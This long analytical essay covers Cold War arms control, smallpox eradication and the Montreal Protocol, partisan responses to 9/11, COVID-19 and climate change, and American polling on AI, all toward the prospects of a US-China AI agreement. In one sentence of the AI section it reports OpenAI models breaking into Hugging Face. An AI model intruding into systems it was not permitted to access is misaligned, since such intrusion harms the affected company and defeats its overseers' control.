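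The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did more for public health than for disarmament. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped spreading fallout through atmospheric tests, but they routinely tested underground. China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, held 22 more atmospheric tests through 1980, and France held 50 in the South Pacific.

### Keeping the bomb from others

American and Soviet leaders agreed more easily on what other countries should give up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature on 1 July 1968, let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. Brazil's government considered this an affront to its sovereignty, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). American officials worried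 that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" while still a member, then leave the treaty and quickly build a bomb.

Historians disagree about why the superpowers worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a discussion on ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security, Leopoldo Nuti questioned an account that stressed the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union and France's policies toward NATO. He gave more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb and to the Soviet Union's progress toward rough nuclear parity with the United States. None of these explanations depends on good relations between Washington and Moscow, and the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after signing the treaty.

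Even so, the treaty has lasted. By 2010, every country except India, Israel and Pakistan had joined, and North Korea was the only one to have joined, left and tested a bomb (Carnegie Endowment 2010). Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine today. American and Soviet security guarantees to their allies probably account for some of the difference. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is now weakening the system.

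### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox is the closest of these cases to Sherif's joint tasks. In 1958, soon after the Soviet Union returned to the World Health Organization (WHO) from a long boycott, its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed eradicating the disease worldwide. At the WHO assembly in Minneapolis, he acknowledged his American hosts by quoting Thomas Jefferson's prediction that future nations would know of smallpox only from history. Even so, the campaign remained short of money for years.

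The campaign to eradicate smallpox became a serious effort in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year. Donald Henderson, an American doctor, led it from the WHO's headquarters in Geneva. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and specialists. Neither country could have eradicated smallpox alone, because each lacked access to some of the places where it survived.

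The two superpowers could hardly disagree about the danger of smallpox. It produces an unmistakable rash and has no animal host, and a vaccine had existed since 1796. Both countries had already eliminated it at home, but travellers could bring it back. Around the new year of 1960, a man returning from India started an outbreak in Moscow that infected more than 40 people. Eradication would also let both countries end vaccination at home, which was costing the United States roughly $150 million a year.

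Checking for smallpox was also simple, at least in principle. Health workers went from house to house with photographs of the rash and offered rewards for reported cases. International commissions then reviewed the records and searched again before they declared a country free of smallpox. None of this required access to missile bases or weapons laboratories. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

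By then, Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and the United States was organizing a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Twenty years of joint work had not reconciled the two governments. The doctors involved often came to respect one another, much as the Rattlers and Eagles did, but they were only a few hundred in countries of more than 200 million people each.

An agreement covering the same virus failed. In 1972, both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. According to Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, its scientists prepared smallpox as a weapon even after Soviet vaccine had helped to eradicate the disease. Soviet leaders evidently saw no contradiction in this, since they had nothing to gain by cheating in the eradication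 campaign and nobody could check whether they were following the treaty.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light would mean more skin cancer. British scientists reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Researchers had not proved that CFCs caused this loss when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The signatories agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and in 1990 they decided to end it.

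The Montreal Protocol is a weaker test of Reagan's idea than it seems, because the United States and the Soviet Union were not the main opponents. The Americans argued mostly with the European Community, whose manufacturers wanted looser limits, and later with China and India, which wanted help with the cost. Soviet negotiators won a clause that let them finish CFC plants already in their five-year plan. Relations between Reagan and Gorbachev had also begun to improve before the talks ended, so the protocol can't have caused the improvement.

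American companies had their own reasons to support a treaty. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and its manufacturers wanted foreign competitors to face limits too. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A US government analysis estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country tens of billions of dollars over almost a century and bring benefits worth trillions, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths. By that estimate, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did the same.

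Other countries might still have left it to the Americans and Europeans to cut CFCs. The protocol discouraged this by banning trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. Suppose, for illustration, that joining would cost a country $30 million, and that each trading partner inside the treaty would cut its purchases by $2 million if the country stayed out. Staying out would cost less than joining if ten partners were inside ($20 million), but more if sixteen were ($32 million). Trade rules can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, in which each new member gives the others another reason to join.

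In 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol created a fund to help poorer countries follow its rules, with $160 million for the first three years and $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

Governments report their own production, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, researchers announced that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the findings came out and the Chinese authorities cracked down. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending production but closed its plants by 2000 with foreign money. In both cases, other members discovered a violation and had a way to end it without a confrontation.

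### Why some agreements held

Fear alone explains little about when rival states have cooperated. Everyone who rejected the 1946 plans knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and smallpox was only a minor danger to both superpowers by the time they worked together against it. The Cuban crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to talk, but it didn't settle their disagreement over the number of inspections.

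Self-interest fits every case, but it is hard to test as an explanation because a historian can find some advantage to both sides in any treaty they signed. A more testable version is that rivals will cooperate as long as neither has to give up what they are competing for and each can check on the other without learning too much.

| | What the main rivals had to give up | How others could check | Outcome |
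|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The bomb, or the chance to build one | Inspectors throughout both countries | No agreement |
| Hotline | Nothing | Using the line | In service since 1963 |
| Limited Test Ban | Tests that spread fallout | Instruments outside the other country | The three original signatories complied |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Helping others to get the bomb | Inspectors in countries without bombs | Nearly universal, with a few defections |
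| Smallpox eradication | Vaccine, money and staff | Searches for patients | Disease eradicated in 1980 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ weapons | No inspections | Secret Soviet violations |
| Montreal Protocol | CFCs, with substitutes on the way | Production reports and air samples | Nearly all production ended |

The pattern is clear, but it doesn't explain the timing of agreements. The superpowers could have agreed to a partial nuclear test ban in 1959, when they competed over much the same things as in 1963 and could already detect explosions in the air. Reaching one took four more years, a near-war over Cuba and much personal diplomacy. Interests seem to have limited what the two governments could agree on, while fear and trust affected how soon they agreed.

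Cheap substitutes made the ozone agreement much easier, because people could keep their refrigerators and change only a gas inside them. Underground testing made the test ban easier in a similar way, since weapons designers could keep working, though at greater expense. Moving tests underground reduced the radioactive fallout reaching children's bones, but it was bad for arms control. In 1946, by contrast, neither the American nor the Soviet government could think of a substitute for the bomb, and the world authority that Baruch promised did not replace having the weapon itself.

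Some political scientists give more credit to networks of scientists. Peter Haas called them epistemic communities, meaning experts in different countries who share an understanding of a problem and its solution. When governments are unsure what to do, these experts may give them the same advice, even if the governments distrust each other. The ozone layer is the best evidence for this view. About 150 scientists from 11 countries worked on a joint assessment before the treaty, so negotiators could discuss cuts without first having to settle whose figures to use.

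The nuclear scientists had a mixed record. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviets about international control, and Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes". Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, drafted most of the report on which Baruch based his plan. Truman dismissed Oppenheimer as a "cry-baby scientist". Zaidi and Dafoe note that scientists outside the official circle predicted the arrival of a Soviet bomb more accurately than General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project. But Truman listened to Groves, who had the secret information. Oppenheimer's scheme for separating peaceful from military uses also depended on his mistaken belief that engineers could "denature" uranium so that it would run a power station but not explode.

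Scientists had more influence when governments asked for their help. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. But a few months later, American officials announced that, based on new data, underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The officials had overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and the work was so secret that no one found the error for years. The Soviets, who had challenged the figures from the start, thought the Americans were stalling.

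Informal contacts could mislead too. At a 1962 meeting of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from East and West, participants discussed sealed, unmanned seismic stations that might replace some inspections. Khrushchev mistook the idea for a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy had to explain that the American scientists spoke only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist. Even so, both leaders went on to negotiate where such stations might be placed.

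These episodes fit the laboratory result that people cooperate better when they know where the danger point is. Scientists helped most when they could tell both governments how large an explosion a monitoring post would detect, or how much ozone a ton of CFCs would destroy, and much less when they could only warn of catastrophe, as Bohr did.

A feeling of common humanity is harder to find in the record than any of these causes. Baruch's appeal to it failed, and although Kennedy got a treaty after making a similar appeal, he and Khrushchev also had other reasons to want one. In the smallpox campaign, fellow feeling among doctors grew out of their work together. Sherif also saw cooperation come before fellow feeling at his summer camp, whereas Reagan imagined that the feeling would come first.

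These cases are too few to support strong conclusions. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and they forget most of the proposals that never reached negotiations. Including the Baruch Plan and the germ weapons treaty corrects for this only slightly. The ozone negotiators also had good science, affordable substitutes, supportive companies and money for poorer countries, so their success doesn't show which of these were necessary. Zaidi and Dafoe treat even the well-documented Baruch Plan as a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the outcome. Most of these agreements also involved the United States and the Soviet Union, whose habits may not carry over to Washington and Beijing.

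### How AI differs

The dangers in these cases produced visible evidence, such as a ruined city, a scarred face or a map of ozone loss. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the risk of an AI accident is subtler and more theoretical. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face gave people a concrete example, but an intrusion into one company did far less harm than the bombing of Hiroshima. A government that doubts the larger danger can still treat such an incident as a security flaw that engineers will fix.

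AI is also worth far more than anything these treaties restricted. CFCs were a useful product with a modest market, and atmospheric nuclear tests earned no profit. AI already matters to much of the economy, and states hope it will bring military power as well. Once a country can strike back after a surprise attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar plateau for AI, so a government might never feel it had enough. Less capable systems may be a partial substitute if they could provide most of the medical and industrial benefits without the risk of losing control. But a government would settle for them only if it believed its rival had done so too.

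Governments owned the bomb programmes of the 1940s and could order them to stop, whereas private companies develop most AI today, and smaller groups can copy or adapt what they publish. *Silicon Sovereigns (2025)* argues that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while weaponized AI is likely to be neither. This is truer of AI in general than of the most advanced systems, which only a few companies in two countries can afford to train. DuPont and a handful of other firms produced most of the world's CFCs, which made the ozone problem easier to manage.

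Checking compliance may be the hardest part of an agreement on AI. Training the most advanced systems requires huge data centres, and inspectors could find these and measure their electricity use. But the same chips can run a hospital's software, help design a drug or train a dangerous model, and these uses look much alike from outside. To tell them apart, inspectors might have to examine the code and data inside, which could also reveal commercial and military secrets. Khrushchev feared what foreign inspectors might learn, and a government would have more reason to fear inspections of a building that held its most valuable technology.

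In some ways, cooperation on AI should be easier than cooperation on the bomb was in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and that their interests are less completely opposed. No country has a monopoly of advanced AI comparable to the American monopoly of the bomb in 1946, so the United States and China could give up similar things at the same time. This would help with the fairness problem that defeated Baruch's sequence of steps. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's related warning that rivals won't accept a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

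The test ban is a possible model for a first agreement if full control proves impossible. The two governments could restrict only the activity that each can see from outside, such as the largest training runs, and leave the rest for later. But after the 1963 ban, weapons designers moved their tests underground. AI companies might likewise find ways to train powerful systems in smaller or more scattered data centres, and the danger could then grow even while both governments kept the agreement.

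## Political parties under outside threats, COVID-19 and climate change

American presidents need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, which almost always requires votes from both parties. A president who wanted an AI treaty with China would therefore need Republicans and Democrats to see the danger from AI similarly, and to keep doing so through several elections. Terrorism, COVID-19 and climate change have all threatened supporters of both parties, but they affected how the parties treated each other very differently.

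### The rally after September 2001

A rally effect is a sudden rise in approval of the president after a dramatic international event. The largest on record followed the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) reports that George W. Bush's approval rose from 51 percent the day before the attacks to 86 percent four days after them. It peaked at 90 percent. The next largest jump, when Bush's father went to war with Iraq in 1991, was 18 points.

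Most Republicans already approved of Bush, so the rally consisted mainly of Democrats and independents.

| | Republicans who approved | Democrats who approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | 89% | 28% | 61 points |
| 21 September 2001 | 98% | 84% | 14 points |
| Early October 2002 | 95% | 45% | 50 points |

Within about a year, the parties had moved three-quarters of the way back to their old distance. The rally was still a long one. Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002) reported that Bush's approval stayed within five points of its peak for 16 weeks, compared with typically one to four weeks for earlier presidents. Trust in government fell back further. Moore's *Rally Effect of 9/11 Terrorist Attacks Virtually Gone* (2002) found that a year later, trust in how the government handled problems at home and abroad was only three points above its level before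 the attacks.

People can also approve of a president in wartime without becoming more supportive of his party. The share of Americans who called themselves Republicans was 32 percent both before and after the attacks. In a January 2002 ABC News poll, 69 percent said they trusted the government when the question mentioned national security and terrorism, but only 38 percent did when it mentioned the economy, health care and other domestic matters. Americans trusted the government on security, which was on their minds for a while, but they had not become more trusting in general.

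Political scientists disagree about what causes rallies. Some think people turn to the president as a symbol of the nation. Richard Brody argued that rallies happen when opposition leaders keep quiet, so the news contains little criticism. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that patriotism starts a rally and opposition leaders largely determine how long it lasts. They point out that politicians also take cues from voters. Republican presidential candidate John Connally criticized Jimmy Carter the day after Iranians seized American hostages in 1979, and the public reacted so badly that he reversed himself.

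After the September 11 attacks, the parties in Congress cooperated, but only on a narrow range of issues. The Christian Science Monitor's *Congress rallies 'round the flag, but division lurks* described members hastily taking back partisan remarks in the week after the attacks, but predicted fights over civil liberties and the economy. Only one member of Congress voted against authorizing force in September 2001. In October 2002, most House Democrats voted against authorizing war in Iraq. *Foreign policy, bipartisanship and the paradox of post-September 11 America* (2011) analysed House votes from 1889 to 2008 and found that the parties were most likely to agree on foreign policy when a threat coincided with a strong economy and each party drew support from many regions. All three conditions held during the Cold War, but they did not all hold after 2001.

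The threat at first united Americans, but the parties later came to disagree even about who the enemy was. In November 2001, 59 percent of Americans, including majorities in both parties, had a favourable view of Muslim Americans, up from 45 percent in March. Pew Research Center's *Two Decades Later, the Enduring Legacy of 9/11* (2021) also reports that the share of Republicans who believed Islam encourages violence more than other religions do rose from 32 percent in 2002 to 72 percent in 2021. Among Democrats, it rose from 23 to 32 percent.

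### Do foreign threats unite Americans?

Many commentators believe the Soviet threat kept American politics civil, and that China could do the same. The timing of the Cold War's end is weak evidence for this, because southern states were moving to the Republicans at the same time and Congress was changing its rules in ways that rewarded party loyalty. The political scientist Rachel Myrick studied particular crises instead of whole eras.

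She first examined speeches in Congress between 1873 and 2017 about 30 countries that had triggered security crises for the United States. A program predicted each speaker's party from the words of the speech. If it did no better than a coin toss, the parties were talking about the country in the same way, and the more often it was right, the more their language differed. In 2015 and 2016, for instance, the word "billion" in a speech about Iran suggested that the speaker was a Republican, because Republicans were attacking Barack Obama for returning $1.7 billion to Tehran. Crises had little consistent effect on the program's accuracy. In the more distant past, they were associated with less partisan language, but that result depended on a handful of crises before 1940.

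Myrick then compared how Republicans and Democrats rated the president in 1,457 national polls between 1953 and 2012. The gap between their ratings narrowed during crises, but half of this effect had disappeared by the next poll, usually a week or two later. Divisions in Congress and approaching elections explained much more of the gap. Presidential approval is only a proxy for feelings about the other party, though the two moved closely together.

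Her third test was a June 2019 experiment with 2,500 Americans. Most read a real intelligence warning about China, which she attributed either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. The rest read nothing. Republicans and Democrats who read the warning attributed to experts differed about a third as much in how threatening they found China as those who read nothing. With the warning attributed to the Trump administration, they differed twice as much as those who read nothing, because Republicans became more worried and Democrats did not. None of the versions clearly improved feelings toward the other party. The average gain was one to three points on a 100-point scale, which could easily have been chance.

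In this experiment, the parties could come to see a danger alike without liking each other any better or agreeing on policy. The expert warning did not bring them together on whether to use force against China.

Other researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, and added a version that attributed the warning to Joe Biden. Both parties became more willing to raise military spending and to restrict trade and scientific exchange with China, and this time it hardly mattered who gave the warning. One Democrat wrote that they distrusted the Trump administration but found its report credible. The researchers think the messenger mattered little because both parties' leaders had by then agreed that China was a threat. Yet dislike of the other party did not fall on any of the study's four measures.

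Partisan polarization fell in experiments by Schwartz and Tierney (2025), in *Us And Them*, but only when they combined a vivid description of the Chinese threat with news that policymakers from both parties agreed about it. The vivid description alone did not reduce polarization. The combination also made people more willing to break norms on the use of force against China.

That side effect is a serious problem for anyone who hopes AI will reconcile both the parties and the countries. Fear of China may bring Republicans and Democrats a little closer, but by treating China as the outgroup. An American politician who wants votes from both parties for AI safety may be tempted to warn about Chinese AI, which would make an agreement with China harder to reach.

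The consensus on China did not last either. In a July 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025), 53 percent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Democrats and independents accounted for most of the change, while Republicans still wanted to limit China's rise.

### COVID-19 between the parties

Parties should find it easier to agree about a virus than about a foreign government, since a virus has no ideology and can infect anyone. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most Democrats and Republicans in the United States did agree on restrictions. In a survey from 19 to 24 March 2020 that counted people who lean toward a party as its supporters, 94 percent of Democrats and 85 percent of Republicans considered it necessary to close schools (Pew Research Center, 2020). The gap was wider on closing most businesses other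 than food shops and pharmacies, which 81 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans considered necessary. An early survey by the COVID States Project found that 96 percent of Democrats and 89 percent of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately.

But Shana Gadarian, Sara Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky found in *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* that Democrats were already more worried about the virus than Republicans and more likely to have changed their habits to avoid it. The share of Republicans who strongly favoured stay-at-home orders also fell from 51 percent in late March to 36 percent three weeks later, according to the Associated Press (2020), although 70 percent still favoured them at least somewhat.

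The partisan gap did not close as people learned more about the disease. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined smartphone location data with 13,334 survey responses and found that the gap lasted from April 2020 to February 2021, even among people at higher risk of dying. This casts doubt on the idea that people will set aside party loyalty once they are personally in danger.

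*Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* gives figures for the first 13 months of the pandemic. Republicans reported an average of 6.6 contacts a day and Democrats 5.3. Among people who had contacts, 54.8 percent of Republicans and 65.6 percent of Democrats wore masks. By May 2021, 57.1 percent of Republicans and 74.0 percent of Democrats said they had been vaccinated. These figures are self-reported, and members of one party may have been keener to claim good behaviour. But phone records from early in the pandemic show a similar pattern, with 14 percent less distancing in counties that voted for Trump in 2016.

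Elite cues probably explain part of the gap. Most people can't judge a new virus for themselves, so they rely on politicians and media they already trust. *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* notes that Trump and other leading Republicans consistently played down the danger. Members of Congress had also divided before most voters had to change their lives. Ohio State University's *Twitter posts reveal polarization in Congress on COVID-19* dates an early peak in that division to the week of 9 February 2020. The researchers could identify a member's party from a single COVID-19 tweet about 76 percent of the time. Democrats wrote more about public health and workers, while Republicans wrote more about China and businesses.

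*A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 by members of the Canadian parliament and found none that called the danger exaggerated. It also reported a survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April 2020. Once the researchers adjusted for ideology and background, supporters of the three main national parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or in how much they kept their distance from others. Right-wing Canadians were still less worried than left-wing ones, scoring 0.71 against 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Politicians could have turned this difference into a party dispute, but at that point they chose not to.

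The comparison doesn't prove that unity among politicians caused unity among the public, since the two countries differ in many other ways. It also covers only the first weeks of the pandemic. By early 2022, truckers protesting against vaccine rules were blocking the centre of Ottawa, and some Conservative members of parliament supported them.

### National identity and the scramble for vaccines

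National loyalty may have made people more careful during the pandemic, even if party loyalty made them less so. In *National identity predicts public health support during a global pandemic*, Van Bavel, Cichocka and colleagues (2022) surveyed 49,968 people in 67 countries in the spring of 2020. People who identified more strongly with their nation reported more distancing, better hygiene and more support for restrictions. The differences were modest. People who scored one point higher on a ten-point scale of national identification scored about 0.13 points higher on a ten-point scale of distancing. Across 42 countries, those with stronger national identification before the pandemic also reduced their movement more, with a correlation of −0.40 between identification and movement.

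Dang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between national identity and public health support*, reanalysed the data and think the effect is much weaker. Most participants had rated their own behaviour above 8 out of 10, perhaps to look like good citizens. When Dang and colleagues divided people into subgroups by their answers, the relationship shrank in all eight subgroups they could test and disappeared in three. This criticism is only partly convincing, because they formed the subgroups from the same ratings they were trying to explain, which leaves less variation within each one and would shrink almost any relationship. Their stronger point is that the correlation with movement fell to −0.29 and could have been chance after they allowed for differences in countries' development.

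National identity may have helped people protect their compatriots, but governments were much less willing to protect foreigners. In 2020, the WHO and its partners set up COVAX, a scheme to share vaccines among countries, but the Trump administration declined to join. By that November, rich countries with about a seventh of the world's people had reserved roughly half of the doses manufacturers had promised. In March 2021, Italy blocked a vaccine shipment to Australia. The same month, India, COVAX's main supplier, held back exports as its own cases rose. COVAX had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion.

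Every government wanted the pandemic to end, but vaccine was scarce, and any dose one country used was unavailable to others. In the smallpox campaign, by contrast, vaccine was cheap and the superpowers had already protected their own people. Advanced AI is more like the COVID-19 vaccine, because the companies and countries that get it first expect to gain the most from it.

### How climate change became a party issue

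In the late 1980s, American politicians did not treat climate change as a partisan issue. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1992, he signed the United Nations climate convention, and the Senate approved it within months. But the convention set no binding limits on emissions, so politicians could support it without committing the country to specific cuts.

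Binding limits were harder for both parties to accept. In July 1997, Senate Democrats and Republicans voted together, 95 to 0, against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from limits. Democratic President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year, and Vice President Al Gore was its best-known champion, but the administration never submitted it to the Senate.

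Voters divided after that. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told pollsters that warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two in five Republicans did. The scientific evidence had grown stronger over that period, so a lack of evidence can't explain why Republicans became more doubtful. Merkley and colleagues cite substantial evidence that divisions among political leaders polarized public opinion on the science. Merkley and Dominik Stecula have argued elsewhere that Republican voters were partly reacting against Democrats who championed the issue, not just following sceptics in their own party.

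Republican politicians turned against climate policy at different times. John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, supported limiting emissions and letting companies trade permits. But when the House passed a bill of that kind in 2009, only eight Republicans voted for it, and the Senate never voted on it. In 2022, Democrats passed subsidies instead of limits, without a single Republican vote. Republicans in Congress ended many of those subsidies in 2025, even though much of the resulting investment had gone to districts that Republicans represented.

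### When a danger stays common to both parties

A prominent politician who warns of a new danger can draw attention to it, but also gives opponents a reason to doubt it, as Gore may have done with climate change. Neutral experts avoid this problem only until politicians take sides. Leaders also cannot always control the position they have created. Trump's administration funded the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines, and *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* reports that Republican legislators praised their arrival in "record time". Republican voters were still less likely than Democratic voters to get vaccinated, and when Trump recommended the vaccine at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed him.

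People also judge a danger partly by what they would have to give up to avert it. After the September 11 attacks, most Americans made few sacrifices, because taxes fell and volunteers did the fighting. In the spring of 2020, an office worker could work from home, but a restaurant owner in a county with hardly any cases might lose his business. Miners and oil workers stood to lose more from climate policy than most city dwellers. When these losses fall mainly on one party's voters, its politicians have a reason to question the danger as well as the remedy.

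Whether a remedy fits a party's programme matters separately from its cost. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University tested this in 2014 by telling Republicans about either a free-market answer to climate change or government regulation. More than half of those who read about the free market accepted a scientific statement about future warming, while fewer than a quarter of those who read about regulation accepted the same statement. This may help explain why Republicans accepted school closures more readily than orders to shut private businesses.

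In the 2023 experiment on China, Democrats and Republicans could agree on remedies that mostly targeted foreigners, such as cutting trade and scientific exchange. An AI treaty would instead limit American companies in return for promises from Beijing. Even if both parties feared AI equally, one could gain votes by calling the treaty a gift to China.

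## American opinion on AI by party

By late 2026, most Republicans and most Democrats wanted humans to stay in control of AI and valued safety over speed. But they increasingly disagreed about how serious the danger was and whom to trust to handle it, and Republicans cared much more about staying ahead of China than Democrats did.

### Equal worry, then a new gap

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). These figures include independents who lean toward each party.

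The two parties reached similar levels of concern in 2025 by moving in opposite directions, so the similarity may be temporary. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but concern among them fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025. Among Democrats, it rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025.

Among all adults, the figure was 52 percent in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks this down by age rather than party, but other polls from 2026 suggest that Democrats are now more worried than Republicans. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).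 The gap was about as wide in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,330 citizens conducted in February and March. In the survey, 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Annenberg presents this as agreement among majorities of all three groups. But the survey included only 519 Republicans, which gives their figure a margin of error of roughly 5 or 6 points, so the true share could be just under half.

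Part of this gap may have existed in 2025 without showing up in Pew's question, because a slightly uneasy Republican and a very worried Democrat could both answer "more concerned than excited". People's views of the president may also affect how they answer a question about what the government has done. But that can't easily explain why Democrats consider the risks more serious, so they probably are more alarmed.

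According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 percent in 2025 to 35 percent in 2026. Republicans were still the most trusting political group, but their trust fell the most, so the gap between the parties narrowed. Among all adults, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent.

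### What both parties want

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on both, and on promoting innovation. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about limiting harm to the environment.

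Survey questions that make people choose between priorities are more informative than questions that let them call every priority very important. In a 2025 Gallup survey reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, respondents chose between keeping rules on safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, while 9 percent chose speed.

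*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September 2026, had a similar result. Safety was the priority for 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans, while only 18 percent of Republicans chose innovation. Despite this shared stance, 86 percent of Democrats disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 18 percent of Republicans.

Republicans were far from united behind Trump, though, with 40 percent approving and 42 percent not sure. More of them thought he put innovation first (42 percent) than safety (28 percent). At least 15 percent of Republicans must therefore have wanted safety first while believing that their president did not. These voters could push their party toward stricter rules, or change their minds once its leaders take a clearer position.

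To gauge how partisan AI regulation had become, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump defeated in 2024, would have handled eight issues better or worse than he had. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have done better. The 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Matthew Levendusky, who ran the experiments on American identity and works with Annenberg, found the relative lack of polarization striking. The gap is still very large, but a question that names two rival candidates mostly measures loyalty to them.

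Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21 percent trusted the Republicans, and 39 percent said neither party could do a good job. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle it better, 51 percent picked the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans. The Fox result alone doesn't show how many of those voters had little faith in either party.

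### Trust that depends on who is president

Pew has repeated some questions word for word, so its surveys can show whether the parties are moving closer together or further apart.

| Share who are | Earlier survey, Republicans | Earlier survey, Democrats | Later survey, Republicans | Later survey, Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (2023, 2025) | 59% | 46% | 50% | 51% |
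| Not confident that the US government can regulate AI (2024, 2026) | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| Not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly (2024, 2026) | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The last two rows come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The margin of error in the 2026 survey was a little over 2 points for each party, so gaps of 12 and 13 points are very unlikely to be due to chance.

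The parties swapped views of the government on AI after Trump replaced Joe Biden. Many Republicans and Democrats seem to have judged whoever was in power more than the government's ability to understand AI. If so, they could swap again after the next change of president. This is a problem for any agreement that has to outlast the government that signs it, because voters who trusted one president to enforce a treaty might not trust the next, even if their opinion of AI stayed the same.

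In March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted the United States and a third trusted the European Union. Among Democrats, 36 percent trusted the United States and 54 percent trusted the European Union.

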